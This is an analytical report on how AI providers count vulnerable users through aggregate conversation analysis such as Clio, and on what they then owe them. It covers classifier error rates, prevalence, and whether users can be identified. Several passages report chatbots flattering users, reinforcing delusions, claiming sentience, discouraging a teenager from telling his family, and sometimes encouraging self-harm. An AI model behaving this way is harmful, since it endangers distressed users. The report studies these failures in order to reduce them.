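# What an AI provider owes vulnerable users it can count but cannot identify

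## What a provider can learn about users it cannot name

Companies that run AI chatbots keep records of what their users type, and several now study those records in bulk. A provider, meaning a company that runs an AI model as a service and controls its design and data, can analyse millions of conversations and report only group patterns and rates. Most of the findings are mundane, such as how much of the traffic is programming or homework. But a provider can also find that a certain share of its users are suicidal, losing touch with reality, or getting worse as they use the product, without learning who any of them are.

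The best-known finding of this kind is OpenAI's initial estimate, published on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, that around 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, which makes 0.15% about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, with some overlap among the groups.

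Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. A provider that never searches for signs of distress has no count of distressed users to answer for.

A provider that learns what share of its users are vulnerable could change the model for everyone, build in help that starts when a user writes certain things, or try to contact the people concerned. The right choice depends on what it knows, whom it could reach if it tried, and what it owes them legally and morally. The answers to these questions affect one another. A weak finding supports less drastic action than a strong one, and a provider that could trace the conversations to accounts within hours will have trouble arguing that it knew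 only the percentage of users affected.

### How Clio turns conversations into group patterns

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described one system for aggregate analysis in detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline in which AI models read users' conversations and analysts see only the final output.

Clio takes a random sample of conversations; one published run covered a million. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it in a sentence or so, such as what task the user wants done. (Ordinary code can count simple attributes, such as the number of turns.) Software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k groups, where k can be many thousands. It places k centre points, assigns each embedding to the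 nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. A stronger model then reads a sample of answers from each group and writes a title and a short description. Finally, a model gathers the groups under broader headings, and those under broader ones still, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen themes and work down.

Tamkin and colleagues trace some examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user asks in broken English how to deal with the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. The summary describes this as a request for code or guidance on reducing the load. It is grouped under technical guidance on language models, which falls under machine learning algorithms. The top-level category, explaining concepts and solving problems across diverse fields, contains nothing specific to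 the original user.

The method can be applied to more than programming questions. If a provider replaces the question about the user's task with one about the user's state of mind, the method will sort conversations by distress, though it may not sort them well. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a large provider can hardly cite cost as its reason for not looking.

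Four layers protect privacy. In the first step, the model is instructed to omit private details from its summary. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes the group descriptions is also instructed to omit private details, and a final model reads the descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains some. Private details include names and anything else that would point to a small number of people or a specific organisation, such as a village of a hundred or a business of fifteen.

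These layers limit what a provider can learn. If a problem appears in only a handful of conversations, the second layer removes it before any analyst can see it. Clio can therefore find common kinds of trouble but is poorly suited to finding one person in extreme trouble, which Tamkin and colleagues list among its fundamental limits.

### How far to trust the output

To test the privacy layers, Tamkin and colleagues had an automated auditor score material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 (identifiable to an individual) to 5 (not identifiable at all). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the summary step. Almost all the group descriptions, the only part that analysts see, scored 5, and none scored 3 or below. This is a good result, but the auditor was itself a prompted model, so the test shows only that one model found no private data in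 text that other models had cleaned. The auditor had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. Tamkin and colleagues concede that the safeguards could still fail together if the same kind of detail slips past several models in a row.

To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics, then checked whether Clio could recover the topics. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set, covering "concerning" topics such as drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%. The developers attributed the drop partly to the model's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic chats worse, and partly to overlap between the categories. The lower figure is more relevant to a provider worried about vulnerable users.

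Neither figure covers distress, however. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. They did not validate its judgments of users' emotional states, and Anthropic advises against citing the published accuracy in support of those judgments. The appendix also notes that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however slight. Each conversation also goes into a single group, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If a user spends an hour on coursework and then mentions wanting to die, the conversation may be grouped under coursework.

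For these reasons, Anthropic recommends against treating the size of a group as prevalence, the share of users or conversations in which a condition is present. To estimate prevalence, it suggests asking the same question, with fixed answers, about every conversation and tallying the results. The groups can then help explain the tally. A figure like OpenAI's 0.15% is a tally, so Clio's success at sorting topics is little evidence that the figure is accurate.

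### Clio since 2024, and other providers

The tool's basic design has changed little. Early in 2026 Anthropic began to open it to outsiders in a limited way, and in August renamed it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions and had Anthropic run them over about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. The Oxford group asked how people feel while using Claude, so the tool is already being used to study emotional states, whether or not it has been validated for that.

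Anthropic did change its checks. Its staff read every group description before release, and a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the released data. The team identified no users, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports recovering private medical details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio, and disputes that the Imperial audit settles the matter.

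Part of the dispute is over what kind of assurance is enough. Clio's safeguards rest on testing. The alternative is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one contribution can affect the published result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one contribution may change the probability of any given output by at most a factor of e^ε, so at ε = 0.1 the change is no more than about 10%. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees difficult to apply to rich written descriptions. *Urania* (2025) offers a way around this by building its descriptions only from keywords that many conversations share. The protection still depends on what counts as one contribution. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that a user with several conversations can affect several parts of the output. Protecting each conversation therefore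 gives less protection to a person who has many, such as someone who leans on a chatbot every day.

Other providers now publish comparable analysis, mostly about ordinary use. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies the Urania method to image requests made to Google's Nano Banana model. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports what people use ChatGPT for, by topic, region and age group. According to OpenAI's *Data Dictionary*, these figures come from automated classification of 100,000 consumer messages a month. OpenAI can evidently publish regular figures from its conversations, but the Signals page, updated in October 2026, has none on crisis or distress.

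### Arriving in crisis and coming to harm

Suppose that the figure of 1.2 million is exactly right. It still lumps together people to whom OpenAI may owe quite different things.

Some vulnerable users were in crisis before they opened the app. OpenAI relies on this explanation when it calls distress "universally present in human societies" and adds that a growing user base will bring more of it into ChatGPT. On that view, the service is rather like a public library, where troubled people come in because all sorts of people do, and the question is how the staff should treat them.

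ChatGPT may itself have harmed some users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In trials, users preferred the new version and came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it flattered people and tried too hard to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within days the company decided to withdraw it, and its teams then found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered the version it restored too sycophantic as well. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. These cases make it hard to maintain that ChatGPT was only a neutral setting for such crises, but they can't show how often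 it was the cause, since some people among hundreds of millions will have a crisis in any given month whatever software they use.

The difference matters because we usually expect more of people who cause harm than of people who come across it. If a customer faints in a shop, the shopkeeper should call for help. If the customer slipped on a floor the shopkeeper had left wet, the shopkeeper should also mop the floor and probably compensate the customer.

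A product can worsen distress that a user already had. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide the following March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April 2025. He may already have been in despair when he turned to the chatbot, and it may have deepened that despair. The same may be true of many vulnerable users, a group that includes both people in crisis and people whose condition makes harm from the product more likely or more serious.

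A count of suicidal users can't show whether a model contributed to their distress, but a provider can look for evidence that it did. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, then assess whether ChatGPT had done anything that might have driven the change. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This is a useful lead, but it doesn't establish cause, because a person in distress may both feel worse as the conversation goes on and draw worse answers out of the model. The published examples also involve frustration (a wrong earthquake report, a spreadsheet macro that deleted a user's data) more than breakdown.

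### A class of people and a particular person

A duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, can be owed to a group of people or to one particular person. A highway authority may know from its accident records that two drivers a year die on one bend. It owes drivers a barrier or a lower speed limit, and it can provide either without learning anyone's name. A doctor who sees a tumour on a scan owes that patient a phone call, and improving a leaflet for all patients would not meet that duty.

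From an aggregate finding, a provider can learn that some of its users are vulnerable, but not which ones. Anthropic relies on this limit when it explains why group patterns needn't violate privacy. That some Claude users are job hunting is a fact about millions of people, and nobody can show that any given individual is among them. The same limit prevents the provider from contacting the vulnerable users directly. Most of the measures OpenAI announced alongside its estimate don't require it to identify anyone. It retrained the default model and added reminders to take breaks, and both changes reach users whether or not anyone has noticed that they are vulnerable.

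Unlike the highway authority, an AI provider can help a particular person without knowing who they are. When a user writes about suicide and ChatGPT replies with a helpline number, the help reaches that user at the moment of need, without OpenAI contacting anyone or learning a name. Whether such help is enough depends partly on how anonymous these users really are. Every conversation behind the 0.15% came from an account, and Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work whose results authorised staff can link back to accounts. If a provider could make that link but doesn't, its ignorance is at least partly a choice, and it will need a reason for that choice that it could give to a user's family.

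## Checking what the aggregate finding shows

A provider should check that it understands its own finding before it asks whether it could trace its vulnerable users or what it owes them. A figure like 0.15% comes from a classifier, here an AI model that labels messages by whether they fit a written definition. The classifier may apply the definition badly. Even if it applies the definition well, people can easily mistake a count of conversations for a count of users, or a risk of harm for actual harm.

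### What OpenAI counted

Besides the shares of weekly users, OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 give a share of messages for each kind of distress.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The message figure is still smaller because a single conversation puts a user in the weekly count, and people who are thinking of suicide also write many messages about other things.

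These figures are estimates of what OpenAI called "possible signs" and "potential" planning, not diagnoses. OpenAI warned that they might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. A later figure of 0.10% could mean fewer suicidal users or a narrower definition. A provider can tell which by running the old and new classifiers over the same week of conversations.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of how people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems use chatbots, still cites the 0.15% estimate from 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put the company's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates. Applying the old rate to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people, which assumes the rate held steady while ChatGPT gained 100 million users.

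In October 2026 OpenAI published figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) reports that fewer than 2% of them use it for over three hours at a stretch. The average of under 15 minutes should do little to reassure anyone worried about vulnerable users, because if one teenager in a thousand spent six hours a day on ChatGPT, that would add only about 20 seconds to the average.

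### How many of the flags are false

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to trade precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It gives no figure for precision or recall, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 1.2 million users were really planning suicide.

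The announcement reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating ChatGPT's replies as desirable or undesirable. Their disagreement shows how hard it is to define a good reply. The agreement rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the 0.15%, because the clinicians weren't judging whether the users were in danger.

A made-up provider shows why the missing figures matter. It has 100 million weekly users, and its classifier flags 0.15% of them, or 150,000 people. Assume a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. (Specificity is the share of unaffected users whom the classifier correctly leaves alone.) The flagged users are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

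flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The provider knows the flagged rate and wants the prevalence, so it rearranges the equation:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, prevalence is 0.0005 / 0.799, or about 0.063%, which is about 62,600 people. The classifier flags about 50,000 of them and misses the other 12,500. It also wrongly flags about 100,000 people, which is 0.1% of the nearly 100 million unaffected users. So a third of the flagged users are real cases, and the true prevalence is less than half the headline rate.

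The answer moves a great deal with specificity, here with sensitivity held at 80%:

| Specificity | True prevalence | People affected | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 0% |
| 99.9% | 0.063% | 62,600 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 33% |
| 99.95% | 0.125% | 125,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.175% | 175,000 | 140,000 | 10,000 | 93% |
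| 100% | 0.188% | 187,500 | 150,000 | 0 | 100% |

At a specificity of 99.85%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Below that, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so the assumed specificity must be wrong. A classifier that poor would have flagged more than 0.15% of users even if none were suicidal.

Sensitivity mostly affects how many people the classifier misses. If sensitivity were 50% and specificity stayed at 99.9%, the classifier would still produce about 100,000 false flags, but it would correctly flag about 50,000 people and miss 50,000 rather than 12,500.

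These false alarms are acceptable if the provider shows 150,000 people a helpline number, but not if it sends the police to their homes.

### Measuring the errors

The provider therefore needs to know the classifier's specificity to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and a small test can't measure it that precisely. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier makes no mistakes on n unaffected cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the provider would have to check about 3,000 unaffected cases and find no errors.

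Published tests of classifiers fall well short of establishing whether a condition affects one user in 700 or one in 7,000. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, compared its classifier's severity ratings with one person's ratings of 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. For a 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic set a threshold of 80% agreement between Claude and human raters. These levels of agreement are respectable for such subjective judgments, and good enough to show which topics cause the most trouble.

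A rating that is off by one level can also matter more than it seems. On Anthropic's figures, Claude rated users as moderately vulnerable in about 1 in 55 conversations and severely vulnerable in about 1 in 330. Moderate cases are six times as common, so if the classifier mistook a tenth of them for severe ones, those errors would make up more than half of the severe group. Sharma and colleagues also report an error that lowers the count. A cheaper model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and in a test it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe.

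It is easier to measure precision directly, by having people read the flagged cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had an AI model apply 28 labels to users' chat logs, and two of the researchers then read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). So a provider can't assume that a classifier will be equally precise for different kinds of crisis. It also can't assume 85% precision for its own suicidal flags, because the researchers had set a high threshold to reduce false alarms. A lower threshold would catch more cases but with lower precision.

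Their count also shows how much these rates depend on definitions. The 69 confirmed messages are about 0.02% of all messages in the logs, including the chatbot's. That is lower than OpenAI's 0.05% across ChatGPT, even though the logs came from 19 people who reported psychological harm, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. OpenAI included implicit signs, which probably explains some of the gap, and false alarms may explain some of the rest.

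Fiction is one source of false alarms. Moore and colleagues revised their instructions many times to help the model distinguish roleplay from sincere statements. Sharma and colleagues found a group of "vulnerable" conversations in which users were writing stories about suicidal characters, and couldn't tell how much the themes applied to the writers. Their classifier for users who treat Claude as a master also flagged users who made Claude call them master.

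Somebody has to read private conversations to run these checks. Sharma and colleagues validated their classifier on conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. This respects privacy, but people who rate their chats may not be typical Claude users.

Missed cases are harder to count. Some people hint at suicide or use euphemisms, and in the example above a reviewer would have to check about 8,000 unflagged users to find one the classifier had missed. A tester can instead write conversations with known content and see what the system catches. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes such a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网's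 *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably finished by then. The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The alert system isn't the classifier behind the 0.15%, so the test doesn't measure that classifier's sensitivity. But the dispute shows that a scripted test can give a miss rate only if it matches the conditions of real use.

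### Conversations, people and weeks

Sharma and colleagues ran Anthropic's Clio on a week of Claude conversations from December 2025 to look for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe problem was the potential for reality distortion, such as when Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. In about 1 in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for instance because of an acute crisis or an imminent threat to their safety.

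These are shares of conversations, and no fixed ratio converts them into shares of people. If 99 users each have one ordinary conversation in a week and one user has 20 that all show distress, distress appears in 17% of conversations but affects 1% of users. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability. Those could come from 300,000 people, or from far fewer people who return repeatedly.

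The Claude figure of 1 in 300 is the share of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found any kind of acute vulnerability, while OpenAI's 0.15%, or about 1 in 700, is the share of users who showed signs of suicidal planning. Most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as moderately or severely vulnerable contained no explicit sign of self-harm. It would therefore also be a mistake to conclude from the two figures that Claude's users are twice as troubled as OpenAI's.

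The choice of unit also affects the error rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only one message in 50,000. If the errors are independent, a user who sends 50 messages a week has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false flag each week, which is the 99.9% specificity in the example above. A user who sends 500 has about a 1 in 100 chance. Heavy users will therefore get more false flags than light users, and a provider could mistake this for a link between heavy use and distress.

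The yearly total depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the total after a year could range from 1.2 million people, if they were the same every week, to about 62 million, or 7.8% of users, if they were different every week. The provider can find out where the total falls by counting distinct accounts over the whole year, and it should, because people in a lasting crisis need different help from people who had one terrible week. But false alarms also accumulate. If each weekly check had a specificity of 99.9% and its errors were independent, about 5% of unaffected users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year.

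### Risk of harm and harm

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. When they searched for signs of actual harm, the rates were lower. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it, often after sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

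The researchers regard these rates as likely lower bounds, since many people who come to harm never return to the chat to say so. They are right that cases would be missed, but false alarms would inflate the rates, and the researchers had checked these particular classifiers on only a handful of known examples. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, one false alarm in about every 4,000 conversations would account for half of what they found.

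The evidence suggests that users' own ratings don't reliably show which conversations did harm. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to regret what they had done, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, presumably because those users didn't know they had anything to complain about.

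Test scores can mislead as well. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. The 9% apparently comes from an automated test in which the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI picked those conversations because the model was likely to fail on them, and warned that the error rates didn't represent ordinary use.

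### What a single conversation leaves out

Because of privacy limits, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts. They couldn't follow a user across conversations, so they couldn't see a belief form over a month.

Moore and colleagues could connect a user's conversations because users and their relatives gave them the logs. The 19 users had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots over 4,761 conversations, and some had sent tens of thousands within a few months. One began by asking a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A tool that classifies one transcript at a time would probably label this user's early conversations as creative writing. It might flag the last one as delusional, but it couldn't connect them.

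Full logs also make it possible to measure which kinds of messages tend to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

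A provider can't estimate prevalence from this study, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who said chatbots had harmed them and excluded logs that showed no delusions. They also had no comparison group of unharmed users, who may receive just as much flattery and romance. The researchers acknowledge that romantic messages may keep people talking, or that people who already talk to a chatbot a lot may be more likely to become romantic with it.

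A provider is better placed than either group of researchers because it may hold long histories of both harmed and unharmed users. Anthropic suggests that studying disempowerment user by user could lead to safeguards that respond to sustained patterns. Such a study would require the provider to group conversations by account. OpenAI must already do something similar, since it reports a rate per weekly user.

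### Whether the product caused the distress

A provider with a sound count still doesn't know whether its product made anyone worse. An obvious check is to compare its users with the general population. If they are no more distressed than other people of the same age in the same country, that supports OpenAI's explanation that distress exists everywhere and some of it will turn up in ChatGPT.

This comparison is difficult because surveys often ask whether people have planned suicide in the past year, whereas OpenAI counts those who reveal such planning to ChatGPT in a given week. Suppose 1.5% of adults report a plan in the past year. The share planning in any given week would be about 0.03% if each of them planned for a single week, and 1.5% if they all planned throughout the year. OpenAI's 0.15% lies between the two, so its users could be much more or much less likely than other people to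 be planning suicide. A provider would learn more by asking random samples of users and non-users the same questions about the same period.

Even then, a high rate among users wouldn't prove that the product was the cause, because people in distress may seek out chatbots. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes chatbots as de facto crisis support in a strained mental health system, and notes that the causal mechanisms behind reported harms remain unclear. An ordinary rate wouldn't prove the product harmless either. If ChatGPT led 5,000 people to plan suicide who otherwise wouldn't have, OpenAI's weekly figure would rise from 0.15% to 0.1506%, and no survey would detect the change.

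Trends over time are also hard to interpret. In conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The timing suggests the new models played a part, but the rise went on for months, and a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise either, since the rates also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating their chats, but the researchers could not tell which.

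A randomised trial can separate the product's effect from these other explanations. The provider randomly assigns users to one of two versions of the model and compares how many in each group show signs of crisis in the following weeks. Because assignment is random, the two groups should start out about equally distressed, so a large later difference must come from the model. OpenAI could have made this comparison when it tested its April 2025 update, had it been looking for signs of distress.

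Such a trial has to be very large. If one version has a flagged rate of 0.15% and the other 0.18%, two groups of 10,000 would contain 15 and 18 flagged users, a difference that could easily be chance. Two groups of a million would contain 1,500 and 1,800, a gap of about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. A large provider has enough users for this, but a university doesn't. False alarms also make real changes harder to detect. With the accuracy assumed earlier, a model that doubled the number of real cases would raise the flagged rate only from 0.15% to 0.20%.

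The provider shouldn't give anyone a version it expects to hurt them, but it can compare its current model with one it expects to be safer. It also needs to measure distress outside the chat, because users may stop confiding in a colder version, and the flagged rate would then fall even though they felt no better. A short questionnaire sent to everyone in both groups, including those who had stopped using the product, would help show whether that had happened.

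## Deciding whether the users could be identified

A provider that has reliably counted its vulnerable users may still say that it can't identify them. That can mean that no employee has looked, that company rules forbid looking, or that the information no longer exists. What the provider owes these users may depend on which is true, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but people often have a duty to do things they have chosen not to do.

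### Help without anyone knowing

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to show crisis resources for the user's area. ChatGPT can do both without any employee knowing about the conversation. This doesn't break any promise of privacy, since users expect the software to process what they type. These responses work even on a service that deletes every conversation as soon as it ends, so a provider can't use anonymity as a reason for failing to help during the conversation.

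However, the help stops when the user closes the window. If someone writes a goodbye and stops replying, the model can do nothing more unless the provider has built a way to raise an alert.

### Tracing a result to an account

Anthropic runs Clio in two modes, one for research and one for safety work. In the safety mode, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic does this to find accounts used to break the rules and act against them, which those two protections would prevent.

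Anthropic has used this mode to find accounts that mass-produced search-engine keywords, accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and accounts that resold access to Claude. In each case Clio found a suspicious group, designated staff investigated the accounts, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban the accounts in a Clio group, because some may belong to innocent users. None of these cases involved a vulnerable user, but the same steps would work if staff searched for suicidal intent instead of spam.

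Even in research mode, the software needs to know which account each conversation came from so that it can drop groups with too few separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also note that the few staff with access to Clio's secure environment can open individual records within a group. The provider can therefore find individual users, even though an analyst who sees only the group descriptions can't.

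Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* promises that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations and never analyse a specific individual's behaviour. Going back into a research run to find suicidal users would break that promise. A search in safety mode is harder to judge. The same page says Anthropic can link safety results to accounts, but the published examples all concern people who broke its rules, such as spammers, so users who accept those searches may not have accepted a search for suicidal users.

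A research team can also pass on a warning without identifying any users. When a research run finds rule violations, Anthropic gives the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. It could do the same with signs of distress, and the Safeguards team would then have to decide whether to search for the accounts.

OpenAI employees already read some users' messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that is assigned to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. The group is limited by a shortage of staff, not by users' anonymity. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate, the work would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff.

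Rare problems are easier to trace. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules, based on a sample of 250,000. If that is a share of the whole sample, it is about five conversations, which one authorised person could read in a morning.

### From an account to a person

An account doesn't always identify the person using it. A free account may hold only an email address, which may not include the user's name. A subscription adds a payment record, which can lead to a name and billing address. An IP address gives a rough location. The conversations may reveal more, since about a tenth of those in Anthropic's privacy tests pointed to an individual or a specific group.

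How much identifying information the provider needs depends on what it wants to do. It can send a message to the account without knowing who will read it. To call a relative, it needs a name or a contact the user has supplied. To send an ambulance, it needs the user's current location, and a billing address may be out of date. The account holder may not be the user. Families share subscriptions, so an email about suicide could reach a parent or an abusive partner instead.

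People give a provider their card details on the understanding that it will use them only to take payment. If the provider used them to find someone's home, it would break that understanding, and privacy law may forbid it.

### Conversations without account names

A provider may keep the text of conversations but remove the link to the account. If it replaces each account name with a code but keeps the table that matches codes to names, staff can still identify users by looking up their codes. If it destroys the table, staff would have to search the text for clues, such as a name in a pasted CV or a rare illness, or match the time of a message to a login record. This would find only users who had been careless with their details, even if others were in more danger.

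It would also break the promise of anonymity. Anthropic assesses the data it publishes against three criteria from draft European guidelines: the data should contain no combination of details unique to one person, nothing that someone could match with information held elsewhere, and no basis for a specific conclusion about an individual. Stored conversations would often fail all three, even without account names. A search can do harm even if it doesn't end with a single name. Anthropic points out that narrowing a group to twenty real people is much more serious if they were asking how to end a relationship than if they like swimming.

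Anthropic's test covers an outsider working from published data, not the company's own internal use of the tool. The Imperial College team worked as that outsider and failed to re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who could plant conversations and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. This attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult in practice to be worth the effort. The dispute matters to users who worry about strangers, but it has little bearing on what the provider could do, because the provider already holds the conversations.

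### What differential privacy rules out

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a published result. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible outputs E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

In this setting a record is usually one conversation. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

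Suppose someone reads the output to find out whether a particular person's suicidal conversation was in the data. The same output would have been almost as likely without that conversation. When δ is zero, seeing the output can multiply the reader's odds that the conversation was included by at most e^ε. A reader who starts with a suspicion of 0.15% can therefore end with at most 0.17% at ε = 0.1, or 0.41% at ε = 1. Further analysis can't get around this limit, because the guarantee covers anything computed from the output alone.

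This protection barely affects the accuracy of a simple count. If a provider counts each user once and adds suitable random noise at ε = 0.1, the noise will change a total of 1.2 million by fewer than about 30 people 95% of the time. A provider could publish its rate of suicidal users this way every week.

Written descriptions lose much more. Google's Urania system first uses a noisy version of k-means to find the centres of its groups. It adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample, and the software adds noise to the keyword counts. Finally, a model writes a description from only the most frequent keywords, so the privacy of the description doesn't depend on how well a model removes personal details. Google's study of image requests, *How are viral trends different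 from educational and commercial uses*, emphasises this advantage.

*Urania* compares its system with a simplified copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania captured 72% of the topics that the Clio copy found. At the strictest it captured 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300. An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused, though it gave both systems very low scores. The developers suspect that the noise may exclude certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Suicidal conversations are rare, so a provider should check that the noise doesn't exclude them before relying on such a system to find them. It can choose among several methods, since *SHIP* (2026) uses five differentially private systems, including Urania, as baselines.

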